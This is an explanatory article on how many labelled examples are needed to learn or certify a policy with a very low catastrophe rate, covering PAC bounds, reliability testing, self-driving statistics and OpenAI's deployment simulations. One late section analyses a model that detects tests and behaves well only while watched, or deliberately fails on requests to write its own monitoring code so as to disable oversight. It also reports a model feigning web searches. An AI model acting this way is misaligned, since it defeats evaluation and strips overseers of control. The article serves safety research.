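# How many labelled examples it takes to make a learned policy's catastrophic outputs rare

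## What is being learned and what counts as a catastrophe

The sample complexity of a learning problem is the smallest number of labelled examples that guarantees a stated goal. The idea belongs to computational learning theory, the branch of computer science that took shape after Valiant asked, in *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), which concepts a machine can learn in a reasonable number of steps without being explicitly programmed.

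Most goals in machine learning allow some mistakes. A spam filter that misjudges one message in a thousand is still good. The goal is stricter for a system that sets drug doses, drives a car or runs commands on a company's servers. Such a system may behave well on almost every input and still, on a rare one, do something that nobody is willing to allow even once. How many labelled examples does it take to push the rate of such outputs below a target such as one in a million?

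### The quantities involved

A policy is a function that maps each input to an output or action, such as a camera image to a steering command or a request to an answer. The input distribution, D, describes how often each kind of input occurs. A label is a judgement, made by a person or an automated judge, of whether a given output is catastrophic for a given input. The catastrophe rate is the probability that the policy's output is catastrophic on an input drawn from D. This rate depends on both D and the policy, so a rate measured on dry motorways can't be assumed to hold on icy ones.

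We state the goal with two small numbers. The target rate ε is the highest catastrophe rate the policy may have. The failure probability δ is the chance, over the draw of examples, that training or testing misleads us. If ε is one in a million and δ is 5%, there is a 5% chance that the examples leave us with a policy whose catastrophe rate is above one in a million. It does not mean that 5% of outputs are catastrophic. In the counts below, making δ a thousand times smaller adds about 7/ε labels, or a small multiple of that, while making ε a thousand times smaller multiplies the number of labels by a thousand.

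### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard framework, which grew out of Valiant's paper, is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. The learner receives m examples, each an input drawn independently from D and paired with its correct label. With probability at least 1 − δ ("probably"), it must return a function whose error is at most ε ("approximately correct"). The error is the probability of a wrong answer on a fresh input from D. This must hold for every possible D, because D is unknown.

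No learner can meet that guarantee without some prior restriction on what it might be learning. The restriction is a hypothesis class, the set of functions that the learner assumes contains the right one. The problem is realizable if some function in the class makes no errors. Otherwise, a learner can only be expected to come close to the best function in the class, which may still make too many errors.

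The error rate in PAC theory covers every kind of error, including needlessly cautious outputs. If the correct function never produces a catastrophe, then every catastrophe is an error, so an error rate below ε guarantees a catastrophe rate below ε. The converse doesn't hold, because a policy that rarely causes catastrophes can still make many other errors.

A one-dimensional example shows where the counts come from. A controller must decide whether to open a valve at pressure x. Opening is harmless below some unknown cut-off c and catastrophic from c upwards. The learner sees m pressures with their labels and sets its own cut-off h anywhere between the highest harmless pressure and the lowest catastrophic one. Schapire and Lai (2014), in *Theoretical Machine Learning*, a set of lecture notes, work out how many examples this procedure needs:

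- The cut-offs h and c give different answers only for pressures between them, so the error is the probability that D assigns to that gap.
- Take the stretch just above c that has probability ε. If even one example falls in it, that example has a catastrophic label and forces h down to it or lower. So h can overshoot by more than ε only if all m examples miss the stretch, which happens with probability at most (1 − ε)^m, and that is at most e^(−εm).
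- The same argument covers an h that is too low. Together the two accidents have probability at most 2e^(−εm), which is no more than δ once m ≥ (1/ε) ln(2/δ).

For ε of one in a million and δ of 5%, that is about 3.7 million labels to pin down a single number. (Only an h above c is dangerous here. An h below c merely keeps the valve shut when it could safely open.)

Now suppose the danger lies in a band, as when a pump shakes its pipes apart within a certain range of speeds but not above or below it. The learner has to locate both ends of the band. Schapire and Lai allot each end an error of ε/2, which gives four ways to fail, and arrive at m ≥ (2/ε) ln(4/δ), or about 8.8 million labels for the same ε and δ.

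The band takes more labelled examples to learn because intervals are a richer class than cut-offs. Richness is usually measured by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, d, the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every pattern of yes and no answers. Cut-offs have d = 1 because a single pressure can be labelled either way, but no cut-off makes the lower of two pressures catastrophic and the higher one harmless. Intervals have d = 2 because an interval can cover both of two points, either one or neither, but no interval can cover the outer two of three points and skip the middle one.

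The VC dimension d matters because, on a set of inputs where every pattern of labels is possible, labels for some of the inputs carry no information about the rest, so the learner has to see every one. Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), proved that a class is learnable in this sense, with one sample size that works for every distribution, exactly when d is finite. Among the other classes they list, unions of up to s intervals have d = 2s, boxes with sides parallel to the axes in n dimensions have d = 2n, and convex polygons with no limit on the number of sides have infinite d. Counting a model's adjustable parameters does not give d, since a sine wave rounded to yes or no has infinite d even when only its frequency is free to vary.

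### Who decides that an output is catastrophic

PAC theory takes the labels as given, but obtaining them is a hard part of learning to avoid catastrophes. The model that addresses this most directly comes from *Learning with catastrophes* (2019), an essay by the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, first posted in May 2016. Christiano considers an agent that acts over a series of episodes, each of which yields a reward between 0 and 1 and a transcript of everything the agent observed and did. During training, the learner can ask an oracle, such as a quality analyst who reads transcripts, whether a transcript is catastrophic. The oracle accepts invented transcripts as well as real ones, so training can begin before the agent has acted in the world.

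The agent has no oracle in deployment, because nobody has time to review each action before the agent takes it. A single catastrophic transcript in deployment counts as failure, regardless of the reward earned before it. An algorithm's performance therefore has two measures, its probability of catastrophic failure and its total reward if no catastrophe occurs.

That is the online version, in which the agent learns while it acts. Christiano also describes a batch version, where the learner first gets a large number of training episodes. Catastrophes during training are not penalized, and the learner is judged on its reward and probability of catastrophe at test time. The batch version is closer to the PAC set-up. An ordinary labelled example is a transcript with a single step, and the test-time probability of catastrophe corresponds to the catastrophe rate.

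Two differences from PAC learning remain. First, the learner can choose examples as well as draw random ones, because the oracle judges invented transcripts. With unlimited calls, Christiano's learner could search for environments in which it fails and train on those. Second, Christiano assumes that some policies never produce a catastrophic transcript, *no matter what nature does*. This resembles realizability, which requires a function that makes no errors on inputs from D, but it is a stronger assumption because the policy must be safe in every possible environment.

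In a comment under the essay, Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued that whether such a policy exists depends on what the oracle judges. If the oracle judges only outcomes and the environment can do anything computable, then for any observation the oracle would call catastrophic, some environment produces it regardless of what the agent does. In that case no policy is safe, and the problem has no solution. Avoiding this requires either limiting what the environment can do or having the oracle judge the agent's action as well as the outcome.

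Another commenter, rmoehn, replied that Christiano had already done the latter. The oracle sees actions, and Christiano says a transcript should be labelled catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were ones we could fairly expect it to handle. Shah accepted this reading of the text but disagreed about what follows from it. Such an oracle has to decide whether the agent's actions were *knowably* going to cause harm, so the model covers only catastrophes that someone could have foreseen. Shah wanted the essay to say that any real oracle must have this property, and rmoehn eventually agreed.

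Shah's point means that a label must be a judgement of an output given its input, based on what was knowable at the time. For example, a car that moves off when the light turns green will, very rarely, be hit by a driver running the red. If labels record outcomes, the same action on the same input is sometimes harmless and sometimes catastrophic, and no policy that drives the car can have a catastrophe rate of zero. If they are instead based on the action, moving off at green is acceptable and the realizable case is at least possible.

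If a catastrophe is something that a competent judge would have condemned beforehand, a catastrophe rate of one in a million limits how often the policy does such things, but not how often disaster strikes. The judge's competence also matters a great deal. Christiano thinks a human judge may be good enough for weak systems. But a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a person, so he thinks its judge should be a team of humans and AI systems more capable than the system in training.

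*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) defines performance as catastrophic when it falls below a threshold between two baselines. Both baselines come from uninformed ways of selecting a policy, and the typical uninformed policy is a neural network with random initial weights. This definition applies to a policy's results as a whole, so no single label could capture it. It may suit other purposes, but counting labelled examples requires a definition that applies to one output at a time.

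### When average performance is enough

Not every application needs a tiny catastrophe rate. In 2021 Christiano described the "low-stakes" case, in which no small number of decisions matters much and only average behaviour over a long period counts. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) restates the formal version. Let ρ be the most that any single decision can change total utility, k the retraining latency (the number of decisions the system makes before it has learned from the current one), and T the total number of decisions. Stakes are low when ρk is small relative to everything at stake. The goal is to achieve utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned system (one that acts as its developers intend) would have achieved, where O(·) hides a constant factor.

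The argument that this goal is reachable treats a long chain of consequences as a sum of separate losses, one for each step. U_t(y) is the expected utility if the system outputs y at step t and behaves in an aligned way at every later step. The loss at step t is U_t for the aligned output minus U_t for the actual output. Each loss is measured from the situation left by the earlier actual outputs and assumes aligned behaviour afterwards, so the losses add up to exactly the total shortfall in expected utility compared with aligned behaviour throughout.

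The rest is ordinary online learning. With a perfect training signal and a convex loss, where every local minimum is also a global minimum, gradient descent keeps the summed loss within order ρ√T when k = 1. A longer latency multiplies this bound by k. Neural networks do not have convex losses, so for them the bound is a reasonable expectation rather than a theorem.

Dividing by T gives an average loss per decision of order ρk/√T. After a million decisions, this is about a thousandth of ρk, up to a constant factor. When the inputs change, the system does badly until retraining catches up, and the damage in the meantime is assumed to be small. Nobody has to anticipate rare inputs, because the labels come from whatever inputs arrive.

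Buhl and colleagues apply this to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, in an offline datacentre that its operators periodically reset. They argue that such a setting can tolerate some fraction of wrong outputs. They also state that one step of their argument, that continued training stops the error rate from drifting, fails in high-stakes settings, where even a few errors can do great harm.

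Suppose one decision can destroy everything at stake, a value V. Then ρ equals V, and a shortfall of order Vk√T is at least as large as V from the first decision, so a system that destroys everything on its first decision still satisfies the bound. Retraining doesn't help, because it begins after the harm.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, trace the problem to the objective. Online learning normally aims for regret, the gap between the learner and a reference policy, to grow more slowly than the number of steps T, so that the average gap goes to zero. This implicitly assumes that catastrophe is impossible. If each step carries some chance of catastrophe, the chance of surviving every step is the product of the chances of surviving each one, so the total risk has to go to zero, not just the average. For example, if the chance of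 catastrophe at step t is 1/(10√t), the average chance over 10,000 steps is only 0.2% and still falling, yet the probability of surviving all of them is below three in a billion.

Learning by trial and error can be hopeless when mistakes cannot be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a "Heaven or Hell" example in which one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Without outside information, the agent cannot tell which is which before choosing, and it cannot go back afterwards. Some definitions of regret miss this problem because they compare the agent only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes. Under these definitions, an agent in Hell is counted as performing perfectly, because every action there is equally bad.

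### Learning a good policy and showing that a policy is good

The number of labels needed can mean either the number that guarantees a learner will end up with a policy whose catastrophe rate is at most ε, or the number needed to show that an existing policy meets that target. Estimates go wrong when someone uses one number in place of the other.

The number of labels needed to learn a policy depends on d, because the learner has to use them to pick a good function from a class of candidates. The number needed to test a fixed policy doesn't depend on d, because testing only estimates one unknown number, the policy's catastrophe rate. Random examples measure that rate in the same way whether the policy is a cut-off or an enormous neural network. *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion* (2021) describes John Langford's "test bounds", which turn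 the number of errors on a test set into a limit on the true error rate but can't be used to find a classifier.

Research on PAC verification formalizes the gap between learning and checking. A weak verifier gets help from a powerful prover that it does not trust. The aim, as formulated in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026), is for the verifier to use fewer labelled examples than it would need to learn alone. One protocol in *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) uses log(1/δ)/ε random examples, regardless of the size of the hypothesis class, though the amount of communication and the prover's running time do depend on that size. A company that hands its trained policy to an outside tester is in a loosely similar position, since the company does most of the work and the tester checks the result.

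A policy can also be good by luck. Bastani, Bastani and Chen (2026) address this in *A Hierarchy of Policy Learning Problems*, where they compare the difficulty of different questions about policies. An algorithm may find a good policy from very few samples without any grounds for confidence in it, so counting samples alone would make the problem look easy. They therefore let the algorithm abstain, and call it valid only if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it either abstains or is right. Similarly, a model might have a catastrophe rate of zero before anyone has labelled an output. Learning would then need no labels, but showing that the rate is below one in a million would still need millions of random examples. Conversely, a proof that a class of policies takes many labels to learn is no evidence that a particular policy in that class is bad.

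The test labels must be fresh, because a policy that memorises its training examples makes no errors on them and may be useless elsewhere. With enough candidates to choose from, one will also fit the training labels by chance. Schapire demonstrated this in class by having each student write down 20 bits of their choosing, then revealing 10 coin-toss bits as "training data". The best student matched all but one. The other 10 bits were also coin tosses, so that student could expect to get half of them wrong, but again missed only one. The chance of doing so well on 10 coin tosses is about 1%, so the fresh test was misleading too. δ measures the chance of this kind of accident, and only a larger test makes it rarer.

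## Setting a target rate and testing a finished policy against it

### From a risk budget to a target rate

Operators usually decide how much risk they will accept over a whole deployment, and the target rate ε has to be calculated from that. Suppose an operator accepts a 1% chance of any catastrophe over a million decisions. If each decision goes catastrophically wrong with probability ε, independently of the others, the chance of at least one catastrophe in N decisions is 1 − (1 − ε)^N. Setting this to 1% with N = 1,000,000 gives ε ≈ 1.005 × 10⁻⁸, about one in a hundred million. Dividing the accepted risk by the number of decisions gives 10⁻⁸, which is close enough whenever the total risk is small.

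Division is also safe when failures are correlated. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, however the events are linked, so a rate of 10⁻⁸ keeps the total within 1%. Correlation does change how the harm is distributed. For example, a million copies of one heating controller might each make a single decision on the same night and share a flaw that only a freak cold snap triggers. If the cold snap has a probability of 10⁻⁸, the chance of any catastrophe is also 10⁻⁸, far below the 1% budget, but if it happens, the controller fails in a million homes at once. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.01 whether the failures come singly or together, so an operator who most fears a very large disaster needs a separate limit on how many copies can fail at the same time.

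Assuming that failures are independent is more dangerous when it lets someone multiply small probabilities. Two separately written programs that each fail on one input in 10,000 would fail together on one in 100 million if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argue that no experiment can justify this assumption at such low failure rates. To check that joint failures are that rare, a tester would have to run both programs on hundreds of millions of inputs, which is as much work as testing for the target rate directly.

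Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also show that the more decisions a system makes, the lower its failure rate per decision must be. They take a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour missions. A controller that reads ten inputs a second handles 360,000 of them per mission, so its failure probability per input can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. A system that decided once an hour could meet the same limit with a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁰ per decision.

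### The zero-failure test

The simplest way to test a finished policy is to draw n fresh inputs from D, run the policy on each, label every output and pass the policy only if no output is catastrophic. If the true catastrophe rate is above ε, the chance of n clean outputs is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). To keep this chance at or below δ, the tester needs at least ln(1/δ)/ε inputs. For δ = 5%, ln(1/δ) is about 3, so n ≈ 3/ε, which statisticians call the rule of three.

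A tester who tolerates one catastrophe among the n outputs needs a larger n. At a catastrophe rate of ε, the chance of seeing at most one is (1 − ε)^n + nε(1 − ε)^(n−1), which falls to 5% at n ≈ 4.7/ε.

| Target rate ε | Labels with no catastrophe, δ = 5% | Labels with no catastrophe, δ = 1% | Labels with one catastrophe, δ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 4,700 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 47,000 |
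| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 470,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 4.7 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 47 million |
| 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 470 million |

The operator who accepts a 1% risk over a million decisions therefore needs about 300 million labels. One person spending a minute on each label and working 2,000 hours a year would need 2,500 years to finish. In practice, an automated judge has to do most of the labelling, so its mistakes matter too.

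The tester has to choose between the columns before starting. Suppose the tester passes the policy if 3/ε inputs produce no catastrophes but, if they produce exactly one, continues to 4.7/ε inputs and passes the policy if there are no more. A policy just over the target then has two ways to pass, and its chance of passing is about 7.6% instead of 5%.

A policy also has to be much better than the target to pass reliably. A policy with a true rate of ε/2 meets the target but has only a 22% chance of getting through 3/ε inputs without a catastrophe. For a 95% chance of passing, the true rate must be below about ε/58.

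### A limit on every black-box test

A cleverer analysis of the same kind of data cannot do much better, as comparing two nearly identical policies shows. Policy A never produces a catastrophe. Policy B gives the same output as A except on a set S of inputs, where its output is catastrophic. The probability of S is just above ε, so B misses the target. The tester sees random inputs from D, the policy's outputs and their labels, and may use any rule to reach a verdict.

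If a tester runs both policies on the same n inputs, the probability that none of those inputs falls in S is about (1 − ε)^n. When none does, A and B produce the same outputs and receive the same labels, so the tester must give them the same verdict.

Let β be the probability that the tester wrongly rejects the flawless policy A. With probability at least (1 − ε)^n − β, the tester accepts A *and* none of the n inputs falls in S. Whenever both happen, the tester also accepts B. Since it may accept B with probability at most δ, (1 − ε)^n ≤ δ + β. When ε is small, this gives n ≥ ln(1/(δ + β))/ε to a very close approximation.

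With δ and β both at 5%, the minimum is 2.3/ε labels. If the tester must never reject a flawless policy, β is zero and the minimum rises to ln(1/δ)/ε, which is what the zero-failure test uses. So the best possible test of this kind needs less than a quarter fewer labels than the zero-failure test. Methods that estimate such rates from far fewer runs all use something this tester lacks, such as a free choice of inputs, access to the policy's internal workings or a score that registers near misses.

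### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers of life-critical systems faced this testing problem long before anyone tested language models. Their safety requirements had traditionally allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ for missions of one to ten hours. Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to demonstrate the strictest of these, 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission, by running the system and waiting for it to fail. A single unit that just met the requirement would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 units running in parallel, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

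Testers could also fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. Waiting for the 23rd bug alone to appear would take about 340,000 years. For the other five programs in the experiment, the wait for the last bug would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

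Butler and Finelli's one encouraging case is a system that makes decisions rarely but can run quickly in the laboratory. With the same mission budget and a tenth of a second per test, the expected wait for a failure drops from 1.14 million years for a system that takes ten inputs a second to 1.3 years for one that takes one input a day. A policy that makes a few important decisions might be in this position. But Butler and Finelli point out that somebody must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than running the program.

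Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, conclude that a system that has completed n trials without failure has only about an even chance of completing n more without failure. A simple version of the calculation starts by treating every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that the next m are also clean is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), which is close to one half when m = n. By this formula, 99% confidence in the next million decisions requires about 99 million clean trials. That is fewer than the 300 million in the table because the formula averages over all the rates the system might have, including very low ones.

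The even odds depend on the starting assumption, though. Suppose an engineer starts with a 50% belief that the system is perfect and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After a million clean trials, the engineer should put the chance of any failure in the next million at about one in two million. Someone who started with all their belief spread evenly over failure rates should put it at about one in two. A million clean trials are nearly as likely from a system that fails once in ten million as from a perfect one, so the engineer's extra confidence comes from the initial belief. That belief needs separate justification, such as a proof or an inspection of the code.

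IEC 61508, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, highly recommends probabilistic testing for software at its most demanding safety level. But *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that, according to another part of the standard, it is very difficult to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with such techniques.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND report, applies the same arithmetic to self-driving cars, treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. An autonomous fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before we could say with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take 12.5 years to drive that far.

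Driving without a death only gives an upper bound on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculate that to estimate the rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive until it had caused about 96 deaths. At the human rate, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to give a similar upper bound on the injury rate.

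Waymo's robotaxis have since come close to 275 million miles. The company reported 271 million driverless miles in September 2026, according to Loupia (2026), in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. It says its cars had 841 fewer injury-causing crashes than human drivers would have had over that distance, an 82% reduction according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). These figures imply that Waymo's cars had roughly 185 such crashes.

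That is strong evidence about injuries and much weaker evidence about deaths. Kalra and Paddock's test requires one unchanged system to drive 275 million miles without a death, on roads comparable to those behind the human rate. Waymo updated its software over the years it took to accumulate its miles, and it drove them in a limited number of cities. Ordinary crash rates are far easier to measure than death rates. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports on an independent study that covered about 50 million Waymo miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles, against 4.06 for human drivers. That is about 64 Waymo crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 25%. If the same 50 million miles included no deaths, they would only show that the death rate was below about 6 per 100 million miles, an upper bound more than five times the human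 rate.

### Changed inputs and reused tests

A pass limits the catastrophe rate only on D, the distribution that supplied the test inputs. The rate on the deployment distribution, D′, can be at most w times the rate on D, where w is the largest density ratio, meaning the greatest factor by which any input is more common in D′ than in D. This bound holds because each catastrophic input contributes at most w times as much to the rate under D′ as under D.

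Suppose one test input in 10,000 shows an icy road, but one in 100 does after the cars move to a colder city. The ratio for those inputs is 100. If all the policy's catastrophes happen on ice, a rate of 10⁻⁸ in testing becomes 10⁻⁶ in the new city. This worst case is quite plausible, because a condition that was rare in testing was probably rare in training too. To allow for it in advance, the tester would have to aim for ε/100 and label a hundred times as many outputs. If D contains no icy roads, w is infinite and no number of test labels can guarantee how the policy behaves on ice.

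Hostile users can cause the most extreme change in inputs, because they search for inputs on which a policy fails and then send them repeatedly. A policy with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸ on ordinary requests may have a rate near 1 on theirs. *Learning Theory*, part of the research agenda of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists both shifted inputs and worst-case prompts from an adversary among the ways that alignment can fail.

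Changing a policy also invalidates any test it has already passed. If developers retrain a policy until it handles the inputs that led to catastrophes in a test, those inputs have become training examples, and the next test needs new ones.

Developers can reuse a test set to some extent if they learn only whether each version passed, and stop at the first pass. The only result they can respond to is a failure, so the list of versions they would try does not depend on the test inputs. With k versions on the list, the chance that some bad version passes is at most k times the chance for one. The tester can compensate by replacing δ with δ/k, which raises the number of test inputs needed to ln(k/δ)/ε. For 20 versions and an overall δ of 5%, this is about 6/ε, twice the number for a single version.

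Fresh test sets do not remove the need for this correction. If developers produce 20 versions whose catastrophe rates are all just over the target, and each has a 5% chance of passing its own test, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Anyone judging a reported pass should therefore ask how many earlier versions failed.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

It is hard to choose test inputs that resemble a chatbot's future use, because nobody can specify the distribution of what people will ask. OpenAI's approach is to reuse inputs from an earlier model's users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with personal identifiers removed, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. A language model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers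 used the share of bad replies to forecast the rate after release, and could later compare the forecast with the actual rate.

*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI's summary of its own study, reports a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate in real use was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

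Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software environments. With a perfect reproduction of the environment, the largest remaining error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. So for these fairly common behaviours, changes in what users asked from one release to the next made the forecasts only modestly less accurate. Using older inputs reduced accuracy more. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

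According to OpenAI, the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, or 5 × 10⁻⁶. The limit is higher for kinds of misbehaviour nobody has anticipated. Williams and colleagues assumed that their audit would notice a new type if it appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten new types. To meet both conditions, a type must appear about 20 times on average, a rate of 2.86 × 10⁻⁵. For one known behaviour that never appeared in the same 700,000 conversations, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶.

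The operator's target of 10⁻⁸ is 500 times lower than OpenAI's limit. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it is about 10%, and raising this to 95% would take 30 million conversations. Automated judges make a sample of that size conceivable, but a larger sample would not correct a flaw in the simulation. With an error like the one for calculator hacking, a measured rate of 10⁻⁸ would mean a real rate of 2 × 10⁻⁷.

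Agents that act on other computer systems are also hard to test safely, because a catastrophic action on a live system does real damage. Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the results of the agent's commands for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, a model asked to pick the real session from a pair chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code, a database of past results and read-only network access.

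### Failures that a model could place deliberately

The zero-failure test assumes that the policy behaves the same way under test as in deployment. A model that recognised a test could behave well only while it lasted. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether sessions came from an evaluation or from real use. It classified as tests at least 98.9% of the sessions from every type of conventional evaluation, but only 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of conversations simulated by replaying real inputs. Replaying real inputs therefore removed most of the obvious clues. These results show that a model can tell many tests from real use, but not that it exploits the difference. If it did, the label counts above would offer no protection, because inputs that carry a sign of real deployment would have zero probability in the test and the density ratio would again be infinite.

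A model might also cause unusual harm without exceeding its tested rate. *UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025) describes guarantees that a system succeeds in a fraction 1 − ε of cases. Learning theory normally treats the remaining failures as occurring at random according to the data distribution. The agenda argues that the worst case for safety is a model advanced enough to control which cases it fails on.

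A policy with a catastrophe rate of 10⁻⁸ that handles ten billion requests a year will fail about a hundred times. Accidental failures would probably be unrelated to one another, but a model with a hidden aim could fail only on requests to write code for the system that monitors it. Both models could pass the same test, because it measures how often catastrophes happen, not how much harm each one does. If one failure disables the monitoring, the operator may lose the chance to stop the model before the next.

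AISI treats this as an open problem. *Learning Theory* calls for ways to hold the error rate at ε during deployment and to restrict what a system can do when it fails. The alignment team's agenda suggests one simple approach, averaging over many outputs so that no single response takes effect. This is easier to do for a numerical estimate than for a command that runs as soon as the model issues it.

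## Counting the random examples that learning needs

Three million random labels are enough to check a finished policy against a target of one in a million. Learning such a policy can take far more, because the learner may have to learn the safe action separately for each of many rare inputs. *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* (Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, 1989) shows how the number of labels needed grows with the VC dimension d of the hypothesis class. Its proof is easiest to follow for a policy with no safe default.

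### A controller that must act

Suppose a controller at a chemical plant must respond to every combination of alarms by either venting a tank or sealing it. For each combination, one action is safe and the other causes an explosion. Every error is then a catastrophe, so the error rate equals the catastrophe rate.

Because the class has VC dimension d, there are d alarm states on which it contains every possible pattern of actions. One of these is the ordinary state, with probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 are rare states that share the remaining 8ε equally. Sealing is known to be safe in the ordinary state. In each rare state, a separate coin toss decides which action is safe. Whatever the tosses, some policy in the class is safe in all d states, so this is the realizable case.

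Now give the learner m = (d − 1)/(32ε) random examples:

- Each example shows a rare state with probability 8ε, so on average rare states turn up 8εm = (d − 1)/4 times. Even if none of them repeats, the learner sees only a quarter of the rare states on average.
- The labels for those states carry no information about the others, because the tosses are independent. In at least three quarters of the rare states, on average, the learner can only guess, and half of its guesses are wrong.
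- The expected catastrophe rate is therefore at least 8ε × 3/4 × 1/2 = 3ε.

A PAC guarantee limits how often the rate exceeds ε, so the proof must convert the average rate into a probability. A learner that seals in the ordinary state has a catastrophe rate of at most 8ε (any other learner misses the target by a wide margin). If the rate exceeds ε with probability p, its average is at most 8εp + ε(1 − p). For that to reach 3ε, p must be at least 2/7. Since p is an average over the coin tosses, at least one outcome of the tosses must be as bad as the average. So for any learner, the class contains a safe policy that the learner fails to approximate at least 2/7 of the time (about 29%).

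So no learner can guarantee the target with fewer than (d − 1)/(32ε) random examples. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues count slightly differently and state the result for δ up to 1% and ε up to 1/8, but the averaging argument above works for any δ below 2/7. The bound holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power and may return a function from outside the class.

For d = 1,000 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the bound is about 31 million labels, ten times as many as the test needs. A VC dimension of 1,000 is modest. The class of rules that compare a weighted sum of 999 measurements with a threshold has this dimension.

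Only about 250 of the 31 million labels concern rare states. The rest are for the one ordinary state, where the correct action was already known. The learned policy will typically choose the wrong action in almost 400 of the 999 rare states. If engineers then test it on three million fresh inputs, they will see about nine explosions, which is enough to reject the policy. But correcting those nine mistakes would leave about 380 others.

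### The confidence term

The bound (d − 1)/(32ε) is zero when d = 1, so it is useless for very small classes. Blumer and colleagues proved a second lower bound that doesn't depend on d. Two policies can agree on a common input and disagree on one rare input whose probability is just above ε. As in the argument about black-box tests, all m examples miss the rare input with probability about (1 − ε)^m. Whichever action the learner then chooses on that input is catastrophic if the other policy is correct.

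To keep the chance of this at or below δ, the learner needs at least ((1 − ε)/ε) ln(1/δ) examples. For a target ε of one in a million and δ of 5%, that is about three million, as many as the zero-failure test needs. A learner that tosses a coin when it has no evidence is right half of those times, but this reduces the number by only about 700,000. So even choosing between two candidates can take about as many labels as a test.

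A learner needs at least as many examples as the larger of the two lower bounds, which is (d + ln(1/δ))/ε up to a constant factor. When d is large, doubling it roughly doubles this minimum.

Devroye and Lugosi (1995) raised the first bound in *Lower Bounds in Pattern Recognition and Learning* by replacing the 32 with 12 for δ up to 5%, which gives 83 million labels in the running example. They gave each rare input a probability of 1/n, where n is the number of examples, so the learner misses more than a third of the rare inputs however large n is.

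### How many examples are enough

For a finite class of policies, we can also calculate how many labels are enough. A policy with a catastrophe rate above ε agrees with all m labels with probability at most e^(−εm). If the class contains M policies, the chance that at least one such policy agrees with all the labels is at most M·e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ when m reaches ln(M/δ)/ε, so a learner that picks any policy consistent with its examples needs at most that many. Developers who test k versions of a policy need the same correction, with k in place of M.

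For an infinite class, M is infinite, but learning uses only the policies' actions on a finite set of inputs. On m inputs, a class of VC dimension d can produce at most (em/d)^d patterns of actions, where e ≈ 2.718. This is far fewer than the 2^m conceivable patterns once m is much larger than d. Roughly, the number of patterns replaces M, and its logarithm is d ln(em/d). Since m is at least of order d/ε, this multiplies the d term by about ln(1/ε).

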